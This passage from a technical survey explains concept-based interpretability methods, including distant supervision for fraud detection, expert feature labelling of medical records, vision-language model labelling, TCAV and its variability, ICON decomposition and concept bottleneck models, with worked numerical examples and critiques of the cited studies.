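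With the analysts' help, the researchers built a taxonomy of the patterns that analysts look for. Narrow patterns such as "malformed address" and "malformed name" belong to a broader concept, "suspicious billing shipping". The published results cover twelve concepts. Nine describe grounds for suspicion, and the other three mark a payment as legitimate: "all details match", "nothing suspicious" and "good customer history".

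Balayan and colleagues then linked the existing rules to these concepts, making about 300 associations under the supervision of specialists. Suppose a payment triggers two rules. One detects risky styles of product in the order and maps to "suspicious items". The other detects that the user tried several different cards in the past week and maps to both "suspicious customer" and "suspicious payment". The program automatically gives the payment all three concepts. The researchers used these associations to label 9.3 million payments, about 2 per cent of them fraudulent. They call the technique distant supervision.

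JOEL is a neural network that learns the concepts and the fraud decision together. Its hidden layers feed a layer of concept scores, and these scores feed the layer that makes the decision. Training minimises the sum of two errors:

*L* = *L<sub>D</sub>* + *L<sub>S</sub>*

*L<sub>D</sub>* = −∑<sub>*i*</sub> *y<sub>i</sub>* log softmax(*d*)<sub>*i*</sub>

*L<sub>S</sub>* = −∑<sub>*j*</sub> *s<sub>j</sub>* log sigmoid(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

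Here *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for the correct decision and 0 for the other, and *d* is the list of decision scores. *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if the payment has concept *j*, and *z<sub>j</sub>* is the network's score for that concept. The softmax function turns the decision scores into probabilities that add up to 1. A payment can have several concepts, so the sigmoid turns each concept score into a separate probability. As published, *L<sub>S</sub>* penalises only missed concepts, so a network could minimise it by predicting every concept for every payment. The software presumably also used the standard term for absent concepts, −(1 − *s<sub>j</sub>*) log(1 − sigmoid(*z<sub>j</sub>*)).

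Training adjusts the concept scores to reduce both errors, so it can shift a score to improve the fraud decision even if the score then measures the concept slightly less well. Balayan and colleagues acknowledge that naming the concepts doesn't guarantee that the network uses them with their intended meaning.

The best of 71 versions of JOEL caught 22.8 per cent of fraud while wrongly flagging 3 per cent of legitimate payments. The best of 71 versions of a simpler network, which predicted the concepts and the decision side by side, caught just under 20 per cent.

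Three in-house fraud experts reviewed 1,561 payments to check whether the rule-made labels matched expert judgement. For each one, they recorded a decision and picked the relevant concepts from the taxonomy. Balayan and colleagues used 1,000 of these payments to retrain the network and the other 561 to test it. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC) for each concept. AUC is the probability that a payment with the concept scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

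| Concept | Tested on rule-made labels | Tested on expert labels, before retraining | Tested on expert labels, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious items | 0.85 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Suspicious IP | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious billing shipping | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Suspicious delivery | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Suspicious email | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Suspicious payment | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
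| Suspicious device | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| High speed ordering | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Suspicious customer | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| All details match | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Nothing suspicious | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Good customer history | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.33 |

Balayan and colleagues report that expert feedback improved the quality of the explanations by about 13.57 per cent, a relative gain from a mean AUC of 0.539 to 0.613. However, the twelve scores they list average 0.533 and 0.597, a gain of about 12 per cent. The results varied widely by concept, with "Suspicious items" improving greatly and four concepts getting worse.

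The drop between the first two columns of scores is more striking than the gain. The network averaged 0.84 on labels made by the rules but was barely better than chance on labels from experts. It had learned to predict which rules would fire, which was a poor guide to what the analysts saw. If the experts reviewed payments of middling risk, as they normally do, that may explain part of the drop, because such payments would be harder to tell apart than payments in general.

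The expert labels also have weaknesses. Balayan and colleagues checked the three experts' accuracy beforehand and found it was only about 60 per cent. They suggest that the experts may also have understood some concepts differently, which would explain why retraining worsened the results for four concepts. They propose keeping only feedback on which several experts agree.

The concepts for legitimate payments did worst. People write fraud rules to catch fraud, so very few fire on signs that a payment is normal. A loyal customer's payment may trigger no rule, and the program then records "good customer history" as absent even though it has no information either way. On the expert labels, all three of these concepts scored below 0.5 both before and after retraining, which means the network tended to score them higher on payments that lacked them. An analyst would therefore get misleading reasons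 for accepting a payment. The remedy is to write rules for signs of legitimacy or to have experts label those concepts directly, since more payments labelled by the same rules wouldn't help much.

### Labelling features instead of cases

Hospital records pose a similar problem. A patient's record may contain hundreds of codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures, while a psychiatrist thinks in terms of conditions such as anxiety. Reading a whole record to decide whether the patient has anxiety takes much longer than glancing at a photograph. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) therefore ask the expert whether a code such as "generalised anxiety" belongs to the concept "anxiety", and a program applies the answer to every patient's record.

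Each concept is a threshold on a sum of counts:

*c<sub>j</sub>* = 1 if ∑<sub>*i*</sub> *A<sub>ij</sub>* *x<sub>i</sub>* ≥ *t<sub>j</sub>*, and 0 otherwise

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the number of times code *i* appears in the record, *A<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if the expert has assigned code *i* to concept *j*, and *t<sub>j</sub>* is the threshold. Lage and Doshi-Velez set every threshold to 1. A workshop paper on the same method, *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, gives an example from work with a practising psychiatrist. A patient gets the label "insomnia" if the code for either "other insomnia" or the drug trazodone appears at least once in the record. Someone with two prescriptions for trazodone but no insomnia diagnosis has a sum of 2 and so gets the label.

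A reader can spot a problem in this definition. Trazodone is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for sleep, and all the patients in this dataset had been diagnosed with depression. Some probably took it for depression and slept well, but the rule labels them as having insomnia too. One wrong answer about a feature can therefore create hundreds of wrong labels, though the expert can correct them all by removing one code.

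The expert first names one feature for each concept. The program then suggests others, one at a time, and she accepts or rejects each. To choose a suggestion, it ranks the unused features by how much each would improve the prediction of the target class and keeps the top 5 per cent. From these it picks the one she is most likely to accept, based on her earlier answers about features that tend to appear in the same records. It doesn't rely on accuracy alone because adding an insomnia code to the concept "anxiety", for example, might improve the prediction but change what the concept means.

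Lage and Doshi-Velez compared two ways of attaching a concept to data, using a simulated user. In one, the user answered ten questions about features for each concept. In the other, the user labelled whole records, and a simple classifier learned the concept from those labels. They tested both methods on two tasks. The first was to predict from 989 kinds of code whether each of 9,802 patients would be prescribed an atypical antipsychotic within a year of their first antidepressant. The second was to predict from the words in its reviews whether a restaurant had a good or bad rating.

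The program assigned the right concept labels to the psiychiatric records 77.8 per cent of the time when trained with feature labels, and 59.8 per cent when trained with whole labelled examples. On the restaurant reviews, the figures were 70.7 and 61.2 per cent. The classifiers trained on labelled examples also picked up irrelevant words. For the restaurant concept "positive food texture", the strongest words included "addition" and "perhaps" as well as "creamy".

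The comparison favours feature labelling because the true concepts were defined as lists of features, the same form that the method learns. Lage wrote these lists, with expert advice for the psychiatric concepts, and the simulated user accepted any feature on them. Real anxiety may not fit any list of codes. However, counting questions understates the time that feature labelling saves, since earlier user studies that Lage and Doshi-Velez cite found that people label a feature in a fraction of the time they need for a whole example.

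The interview in the workshop paper shows how a real expert might make mistakes. The psychiatrist found most decisions "almost instantaneous" but hesitated over features that were related to a concept without being part of it, such as type 2 diabetes for "overweight". The finished definition of "overweight" still included two diabetes codes and a diabetes drug, so a thin patient with diabetes would count as overweight.

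Transparent definitions also reduced accuracy somewhat on the target class. The concept-based model predicted antipsychotic prescriptions correctly 60.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for a random forest, a standard method that used all the codes. The gap was wider for restaurants, at 78 against 93.5 per cent. The method also needs input features that mean something on their own, such as codes, words or the fields of a card payment, so it does not suit pixels.

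### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models now provide the cheapest labels for photographs. Some, such as CLIP, convert an image and a phrase into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. Others, such as Grounding DINO, draw a box around whatever a phrase describes in the image. Still others, such as LLaVA, can answer questions about the image.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from all three with the reference labels supplied with three image collections: Shapes3d (computer-drawn objects), CelebA (celebrities' faces) and CUB (birds). The table shows precision, the share of a model's reported concepts that were in the reference labels, and recall, the share of concepts in the reference labels that the model reported. Both are averaged over all the concepts.

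| Model | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32% / 30% | 58% / 65% | 53% / 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18% / 64% | 56% / 54% | 97% / 90% |
| LLaVA | 13% / 13% | 69% / 67% | 92% / 66% |

Debole and colleagues call the reference labels expert annotations, but making them didn't require a specialist, and a model's label that differs from them isn't always wrong. The face vocabulary includes "attractive", "big nose" and "young", and people also disagree about when these apply. Shapes3d has eight sizes, from "miniscule" to "enormous", with "slightly big" in between, and nobody could apply these to a single picture without first seeing the whole range. Debole and colleagues suggest the models did badly because artificial images were unlike their training data. Unclear names may also be part of the reason, and an expert could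 fix those with definitions and example pictures.

The high scores on birds should be read with caution for the opposite reason. The 112 bird concepts appear to be the ones for which Koh and colleagues copied each species' labels to all its photographs. According to Debole and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same paper, their prompt told LLaVA the class of the image before asking whether the concept was present. A model given the species can answer from general knowledge about it without using the photograph. Its answer will then match the copied label even when the bird is facing away. In a clinic, telling the model that a photograph shows a melanoma before asking about streaks could cause the same mistake, so the question should leave the diagnosis out.

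The researchers also recorded a concept as absent when LLaVA didn't give a usable yes or no, even after a second prompt. Marking those entries as missing would have been safer.

CLIP sometimes wrongly predicts that a concept is present in an image or absent from it. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) call this "concept hallucination" in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*. They address it by locating the pixels that correspond to the concept, which an expert can also check.

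The models Debole and colleagues tested were small or old even at the time, and were chosen partly because larger ones cost more to run. Current models are far better at describing pictures, so the figures are a poor guide to what is possible today. A large model costs less if it labels only some of the images, which is how De Santis and colleagues (2026) use a multimodal language model in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. But a stronger model still needs testing on the concepts in question, because it may recognize everyday objects well and still miss specialist features such as blue-white veils.

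### Checking and correcting machine-made labels

The accuracy of the final decision is a poor test of the concept labels. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), by Debole, Passerini and colleagues, three models trained on labels from vision-language models predicted the sex of a celebrity with F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99, but scored only between 0.54 and 0.58 on the concepts. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. Testing the concept labels requires comparing them directly with an expert's.

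Checking only the images in which the model found a concept doesn't show how many it missed. Suppose a model marks "irregular streaks" on 500 of 10,000 lesions. A dermatologist checks 100 of those and agrees with 80, so about 400 of the 500 are probably right. She also checks 100 of the 9,500 unmarked lesions and finds streaks on two, which suggests that the model missed about 190 cases and has a recall of 400 / (400 + 190), or 68 per cent. But the 2 per cent rate of missed cases is a very rough estimate. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent, which puts the recall anywhere between 37 and 95 per cent. For a rare concept, most of the checking time should go to the unmarked images, especially those that the model nearly marked.

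The expert's labels can also improve the rest of the table. Debole and colleagues keep the vision-language model's internal representation of the images but replace its answers with a small number of human ones. Each image becomes a point *z* in that representation, and a statistical method called a Gaussian process spreads the human labels from each point to its neighbours. It measures the similarity of two images *a* and *b* as

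*K*(*z<sub>a</sub>*, *z<sub>b</sub>*) = *α*<sup>2</sup> exp(−‖*z<sub>a</sub>* − *z<sub>b</sub>*‖<sup>2</sup> / 2*ρ*<sup>2</sup>)

The similarity falls as the distance between the points grows, and *ρ* controls how quickly. An image close to several lesions labelled "streaks" probably gets the same label, while one far from every labelled example gets an uncertain label, which the expert can use to decide where to look next.

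Debole and colleagues began with 40 labelled images and added the equivalent of 60 more in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. On a set of about 10,000 skin lesions, this gave a concept F1 score of 0.67, compared with 0.42 for the methods that used no human concept labels. These scores average the F1 scores for "present" and "absent", so a program that always answered "absent" would score about 0.45 on this data, slightly better than those methods. The human labels therefore turned useless concept labels into moderately good ones. A network trained from scratch on human labels for every training image scored 0.65, no better than the method that used 340.

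However, the "concepts" in the lesion data are seven types of lesion, each already a diagnosis, and the target class is whether the lesion is benign or malignant. The result doesn't show that 340 examples would be enough for signs such as streaks or a veil, which may occupy a small part of the photograph and have little effect on its position in the representation.

Most of the benefit seems to come from combining human labels with a good representation, whatever method connects them. With images represented by DINO, a model trained only on images, a simple linear classifier did as well as the Gaussian process on the lesions and the faces. But the Gaussian process gave more trustworthy probabilities on the faces and birds, which helps in deciding what to check.

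Debole and colleagues also tested whether it helps to ask people only about the most uncertain labels. In each round they drew 95 images and asked for labels on the most uncertain image-and-concept pairs, up to as many as 60 fully labelled images would need. When CLIP supplied the representation, this raised the final concept score on all four datasets by one to three points compared with labelling 60 random images in full. With DINO it never helped and sometimes lowered the score. Random selection is also easier for the expert, who can look at one image and answer every question about it.

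Labeling 340 images can take many more than 340 decisions. The lesion photographs need only one decision each, because each has exactly one type. The bird photographs need 112 each, one per concept, for a total of 38,080 decisions, or about 53 hours at five seconds per decision.

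## Testing a trained model for the experts' concepts

Developers train most models on target classes alone. A skin-lesion classifier trained this way has no output for "irregular streaks", but its activations may still differ between lesions with and without streaks. The concept activation vector (CAV) of Kim and colleagues represents that difference as a direction in activation space. Their test, TCAV, measures whether moving a photograph's activations in that direction would raise the model's score for a class. The method leaves the model unchanged and needs some examples of each concept instead of concept labels for the whole training set.

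### Building the vector

The dermatologist first picks out photographs that show irregular streaks. The negative examples are usually photographs drawn at random. The developer runs both sets through the network and records the activations at one chosen layer. Suppose that layer has only two units, so that each photograph is a point on a plane (real layers often have thousands):

With streaks: (4, 6), (5, 5), (6, 7)

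Without streaks: (1, 2), (2, 3), (3, 1)

A linear classifier then finds a straight boundary between the two sets. The CAV is the vector at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the examples with the concept. There are several ways to fit the classifier, and the easiest to do by hand is to subtract one set's average from the other's. Here the averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2). They differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so the vector scaled to length 1 is

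*v* = (3/5, 4/5) = (0.6, 0.8)

The negative examples can also come from a related concept. Training with irregular streaks as positives and regular streaks as negatives gives what Kim and colleagues call a relative CAV, which suits fine distinctions better than a CAV trained against random images.

Before using the vector, it helps to check what it has picked up, for example by sorting new pictures by how closely their activations line up with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, so the vector seems to have captured business suits.

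### From a direction to a score

The next step is to find out how the class score responds to the concept. Write *a*(*x*) for the activations of photograph *x*, and *h<sub>k</sub>* for the part of the network that turns activations into the score for class *k*. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h<sub>k</sub>*(*a*(*x*)) · *v*

The gradient ∇*h<sub>k</sub>* lists how fast the score would change as each unit's activation increased. The dot product multiplies each entry by the matching entry of *v* and adds the results. A positive *S*(*x*) means that a tiny step towards "irregular streaks" would raise the score. For five photographs of melanomas, the calculation might look like this:

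| Photograph | Gradient of the melanoma score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.5, 1) | 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 |
| 5 | (3, −2) | 1.8 − 1.6 = 0.2 |

The TCAV score is the share of the class's examples with positive sensitivity, here 4/5 or 0.8. It doesn't measure how many of the melanomas have streaks, or how much streaks contribute to the decision. It also ignores the size of each sensitivity, so photograph 5 counts as much as photograph 2.

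Any two sets of photographs will produce a vector, even two sets chosen at random. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random negatives, typically 500 times, and use a *t*-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. If five repeats gave 0.8, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.8, the mean would be 0.8 and the standard deviation 0.14, so

*t* = (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.14 / √5) ≈ 4.7

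With five repeats, this corresponds to *p* ≈ 0.009, which is below Kim and colleagues' threshold of 0.025. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores with those of vectors trained on random images alone, which avoids assuming that a meaningless vector scores exactly 0.5.

The test is easy to pass when there are many repeats. Over 500 runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 would give a *t* of about 4.5, although a score of 0.52 has no practical interest. The test also reuses the same concept examples every time, so it can't detect a fault in them.

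Kim and colleagues also tested the scores in a case where they could estimate the right answer. They wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different share of wrong captions. A network that relied on the captions would do badly without them, so they measured accuracy on pictures with no captions. The TCAV scores closely matched how much each network relied on the captions, as estimated from this accuracy. Saliency maps did much worse. Fifty people who looked at the maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. But a caption and a picture are much easier to tell apart than two signs in the same lesion.

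### The diabetic retinopathy case

The medical example in Kim and colleagues' paper is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows what an expert can do with the scores. The model graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight, from level 0 (no disease) to level 4 (most advanced). Doctors set the level from signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues used signs like these as concepts and consulted one medical expert about the results.

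At level 4, the signs that doctors look for had high scores and an irrelevant one had a low score. At level 1, microaneurysms had a high score, as doctors would expect, but so did HMA, another kind of aneurysm finding that is more common at level 2. The model also often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the model to give HMA less importance at level 1.

TCAV only measures a model, so it gave her no way to do that. The developers could have asked doctors to recheck the level 1 training photographs that showed HMA, then added more examples and retrained the model. They could also have built a concept bottleneck model, in which people can inspect and change the weight of each concept. Kim and colleagues don't report doing either.

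It is also unclear whether HMA caused the wrong grades. A high TCAV score at level 1 means that more HMA would raise the level 1 score, which on its own would favour the correct grade. To attribute the errors to HMA, the developers would need to show that it raised the level 2 score more than the level 1 score on the same photographs.

### Where the examples come from

A dermatologist may not have a set of images of streaky lesions, and cropping examples by hand is slow. *Human-in-the-loop Extraction of Interpretable Concepts in Deep Learning Models* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes ConceptExtract, a tool that lets a person assemble a concept from pieces of images. It cuts the images into patches, runs each patch through the model and arranges similar patches side by side. A coloured overlay shows where the model makes mistakes, so the user can begin there.

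The user marks a few patches that show the concept and a few that don't. A small network trains on these for about 50 seconds and gives every other patch a confidence score between 0 and 1. The user then corrects patches that the network classified confidently but wrongly, and retrains it. In the standard setting, the user labels ten positive and ten negative patches in the first round and four of each in three more rounds, 44 in all. For the two concepts that Zhao and colleagues tested this way, 16 patches chosen by a person gave better results than 44 that a program selected for their uncertain classifications.

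Zhao and colleagues used the tool on a network that detects lost cargo on roads. The network missed some obstacles in the shade of trees, so the user built a "shadow" concept to check whether this was a coincidence. The network did perform worse on images with shadows. The researchers then added artificial shadows to the training images, and the overlap between predicted and actual cargo (their shared area divided by their combined area) rose from 50.6 to 53.1 per cent. For a second network it rose from 57.4 to 58.6 per cent. These gains are modest, but in the retinopathy study no concept led to a measured improvement in the model.

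Some concepts were hard to find however many patches the user labelled. For "bobby car", a toy car, only about 40 per cent of the top 50 patches were correct using the cargo network's activations, compared with about 70 per cent using those of VGG-16, a general image classifier. The cargo network had learned only to separate obstacles, road and background, and telling a toy car from a dog would have helped it little with that task. If a dermatologist's concept can't be found, trying the same examples on another network helps to show whether the problem is in the examples or the model.

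ConceptExtract's user evaluation consisted only of one computer-vision specialist commenting on a demonstration by video call. By contrast, *ConceptExplainer* (Huang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) lets people without AI training explore concepts that software has already found.

Knowledge graphs can supply examples with even less work. *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval* (Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a user who types "house" first chooses between the building, the television drama, the music genre and the US House of Representatives. The program then fetches matching pictures from Wikimedia Commons or sentences from Wikipedia. If the results are too narrow or too broad, the user can move up to "building" or down to "cottage". Accuracy was unstable with 30 or 50 examples per concept and stabilised above about 200. General collections have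 many pictures of cats but far fewer of anything specialised, so a clinic would need a medical graph and a matching image archive.

### How much the result depends on the layer and the examples

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, point out that a TCAV score can be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next for the same model and concept. They prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the concept activation vector falls as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall in the same way, because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities. In the worked example, turning *v* by seven degrees to (0.5, 0.87) changes the sensitivity of photograph 5 from 0.2 to about −0.2, and the score drops from 0.8 to 0.6. Averaging the scores from several independent sets of random images reduces this variation,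 so it's better to divide a large supply of random images into several sets than to use them all in one.

The choice of layer can even reverse the result. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on computer-drawn shapes and tested how the concept "cross" affected the class "solid red squares". The influence was positive in one layer and negative in another, although a linear classifier could detect the shapes with over 93 per cent accuracy in both. Results differed substantially between layers for 23 per cent of the concept-class pairs in this network and 14 per cent in one trained on photographs. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. If the results differ, the developer should report that rather than pick the layer that gives the expected answer.

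The source of the examples matters even more. Ramaswamy trained vectors for 32 concepts on two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, using the same scene classifier. The vectors detected their concepts well in both collections, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Explanations built from concept labels also changed with the collection. The prediction "hockey arena" depended on concepts such as "grandstand" and "ice rink" with ADE20k, but on "plaything" and "road" with Pascal.

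Tětková and colleagues found a similar pattern with the image model data2vec. When they changed only the random negatives, the vectors' average similarity was between 0.71 and 0.75. When they took the pictures from Pascal instead of Wikimedia, it was between 0.15 and 0.35, even though vectors trained on one source still recognised 65 to 85 per cent of the other's examples correctly. In a space with many dimensions, very different directions can separate the same two sets, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee the right direction, and the TCAV score depends on the direction. Ramaswamy recommends examples that resemble the model's training data, which for a clinic means its own photographs.

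Nicolson and colleagues also tried the method on a network they had trained to recognise melanoma, using 12 clinical concepts, including regular and irregular streaks, from a set of skin images labelled by experts. When the negative examples were random images, the vectors detected these concepts with only 50 to 65 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent when the negatives were images that experts had marked as lacking the concept. For simple features such as a ruler or dark corners, accuracy was 80 to 90 per cent.

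Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical vectors could give meaningful TCAV scores. With the better negatives, the vectors for opposite concepts were often the most similar to each other. The vector for "regular vascular structures", for instance, was more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. The two concepts had the same negatives, so both vectors may mostly have represented the presence of visible blood vessels. A clinic that checked only whether the scores agreed with medical knowledge would have missed the problem, because irregular and atypical signs had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Many of the scores also agreed across layers.

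### Concepts that are hard to learn, and lists that are too long

Some of the 37 concepts in Ramaswamy's "bedroom" example were harder to learn than the class itself, so the model probably does not detect them first and use them to recognise the room. To see how common this is, Ramaswamy compared how well linear classifiers learned the concepts in two widely used collections with how well models learned the classes. Both were scored by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or class is. In the collection used to explain scenes, the median was 7.6 per cent for concepts and 37.5 per cent for scenes. For the bird photographs, it was 2.3 per cent for concepts and 65.9 per cent for species. One explanation of "bathroom" used a toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom".

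The comparison somewhat favours the scene classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them, while each concept had only a linear classifier on features learned for another purpose. Even so, a concept that is hard to detect in the model's activations is a poor basis for explaining its decisions.

Ramaswamy also tested how many concepts people can handle. In a study with 125 online workers, participants marked which concepts appeared in a photograph and then used an explanation to guess which of four classes the model had chosen. A fourth group saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

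| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

Longer lists of concepts took more time to read and didn't help people predict the model's output. When participants could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82 per cent preferred 8, 16 or 32. Ramaswamy therefore suggests an upper limit of 32, but the results support a number closer to eight. Dermatologists would probably recognise their own terms more reliably than online workers recognised objects in scenes, but they would still have to read the whole list.

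### A concept can be present without being used

A network's activations may contain information about a concept even when that information has no effect on the network's decisions. Early layers especially retain much of what is visible in the image. To address this, TCAV uses the gradient of the class score in the direction of a concept vector, but this works only if the vector represents the intended concept and nothing else.

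Nicolson and colleagues used their computer-drawn shapes to demonstrate the problem. They trained a network on pictures in which only triangles were red. When they tested the class "striped triangles", "red" received a high TCAV score. Yet the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images of striped triangles, so it probably wasn't using colour to recognise them. The vector for "red" had become entangled with the vector for "triangle".

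Correlations in the test images can have the same effect. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) tested a skin-cancer network whose training photographs contained no artificial microscope lens, so the network couldn't have learned to rely on one. The researchers added the lens to an increasing share of the melanomas in the test images. A linear probe, a classifier used to detect one concept from the activations, still gave the lens up to 12 per cent of the total importance. Scores based on CAVs also stayed high.

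Rane and colleagues propose a method, ICON, that considers all the concepts and the target class together. It divides the variation in a layer's activations into shares that add up to 1:

share of concept 1 + … + share of concept *q* + share of the target class + unexplained share = 1

When two concepts explain the same variation, ICON attributes that variation to the concept more strongly linked to the activations. The microscope lens had an importance of less than 1 per cent in the last two layers of the network trained without it. In networks trained with the lens on some melanomas, its importance rose with the number of such images, reaching 43 per cent.

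They also applied ICON to a network trained to detect binge drinking from brain scans, which was right 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. The probe pointed to several health-related concepts, while ICON pointed mainly to the person's sex. When they retrained the network on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3 per cent, which showed that most of its advantage over guessing had come from recognising the person's sex.

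ICON's rule for shared variation reduces false alarms, but it can hide a concept the model uses if a stronger concept overlaps with it. A large unexplained share may mean the vocabulary lacks a concept, or the network represents a listed one in a way a linear method can't detect. ICON is purely observational, and Rane and colleagues advise following it up with targeted tests.

A more direct test is to remove the concept from the activations and see what changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues did this with language models. They found the direction from which a probe could read a property, removed it and measured the change in the model's performance. For a vector *v* of length 1, the simplest version is

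*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *v*)*v*

For the lesion at (4, 6) in the worked example, *a* · *v* is 7.2, and removing the direction leaves (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component along *v*. If removing "irregular streaks" changes the melanoma score no more than removing a random direction does, the model probably doesn't depend on that direction. But if the vector also contains "visible blood vessels", the test removes both concepts, so it can't correct for a badly trained vector.

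A model can also use a concept that a probe reads poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a network that counts the objects in a picture after dividing it into small patches. In the middle layers, replacing the activations of the patches containing objects with those from another picture changed the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from those patches. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the same patches with over 90 per cent accuracy, but replacing their activations no longer changed the answer.

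### Concepts and features in language models

Recent work on language models uses sparse autoencoders to examine these directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features correspond to properties people can name, so an expert's concept could in principle be matched to one or more of them.

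*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked a language model's features by how closely they matched a probe that detects whether the model treats a statement as true or false, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent. Switching off the features that ranked highly on both changed up to 27 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number that matched only the probe and 1 per cent for random features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports a similar separation in two smaller models between the features that produce a probe's score and those that drive the text the model writes.

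The gap also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link narrow concepts to broader ones, as in a hierarchical vocabulary. All four models it tested contained such readable directions. Changing them often had little effect on the words Qwen3 14B predicted, but the effect was larger in two Llama models.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation by Kantamneni and colleagues in which features from sparse autoencoders did not consistently outperform simple linear methods at detecting concepts. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for breaking a direction into parts that a developer can switch off one at a time.

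These studies used general concepts, such as truth and category membership, that don't need a specialist to define them. To apply the approach to "irregular streaks", a developer would still need photographs that a dermatologist had labelled, including some of lesions with regular streaks. The developer would look for features that respond to the irregular streaks, then switch those features off and check whether the melanoma score changes.

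## Models that decide by way of the experts' concepts

A concept activation vector can only find concepts the network has learned, and a concept that shows up in the activations may not affect the decision. A concept bottleneck model is designed to address both problems. Developers train one part to score the experts' concepts, and the other part computes the class from those scores alone. A dermatologist can then read the scores behind a diagnosis and change any she thinks are wrong. In its original form, the model needs concept labels for its training examples.

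### From scores to a decision

An encoder *g* turns the input *x* into a list of concept scores, and a predictor *f* turns the scores into the class:

*y* = *f*(*g*(*x*))

The encoder is usually a large neural network that people can't interpret, while the predictor is usually much simpler. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 works on these models and found that most use a linear predictor, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

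Suppose a clinic's model has four concepts, each scored from 0 (absent) to 1 (present). For one lesion the calculation might look like this:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular streaks | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Several colours | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Symmetrical shape | 0.4 | −1.5 | −0.6 |

The contributions add up to 3.5. The predictor also has a fixed starting value, here −2.5, so the total is 1.0. The sigmoid function turns this into a melanoma probability of 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−1</sup>), or about 0.73.

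The dermatologist looks at the photograph and sees that the "veil" is glare from the flash. She sets its score to 0, which is an intervention. The total changes by the weight times the change in the score:

2.5 × (0 − 0.8) = −2.0

The new total is −1.0, so the probability falls to 0.27 and the model now outputs "benign". The arithmetic also explains the melanoma prediction, since the model would not have made it without detecting a veil. If she had instead raised "irregular streaks" from 0.9 to 1, the total would have risen by only 0.2.

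A concept can affect the result even when its contribution is zero. A completely lopsided lesion would score 0 for "symmetrical shape", so that concept would contribute nothing, but the lesion's total would be 1.5 higher than that of a perfectly symmetrical one. Knab and colleagues point out that a low score can mean weak evidence for the concept, evidence against it, or no information either way, and that setting a score to zero doesn't specify which of these the expert meant.

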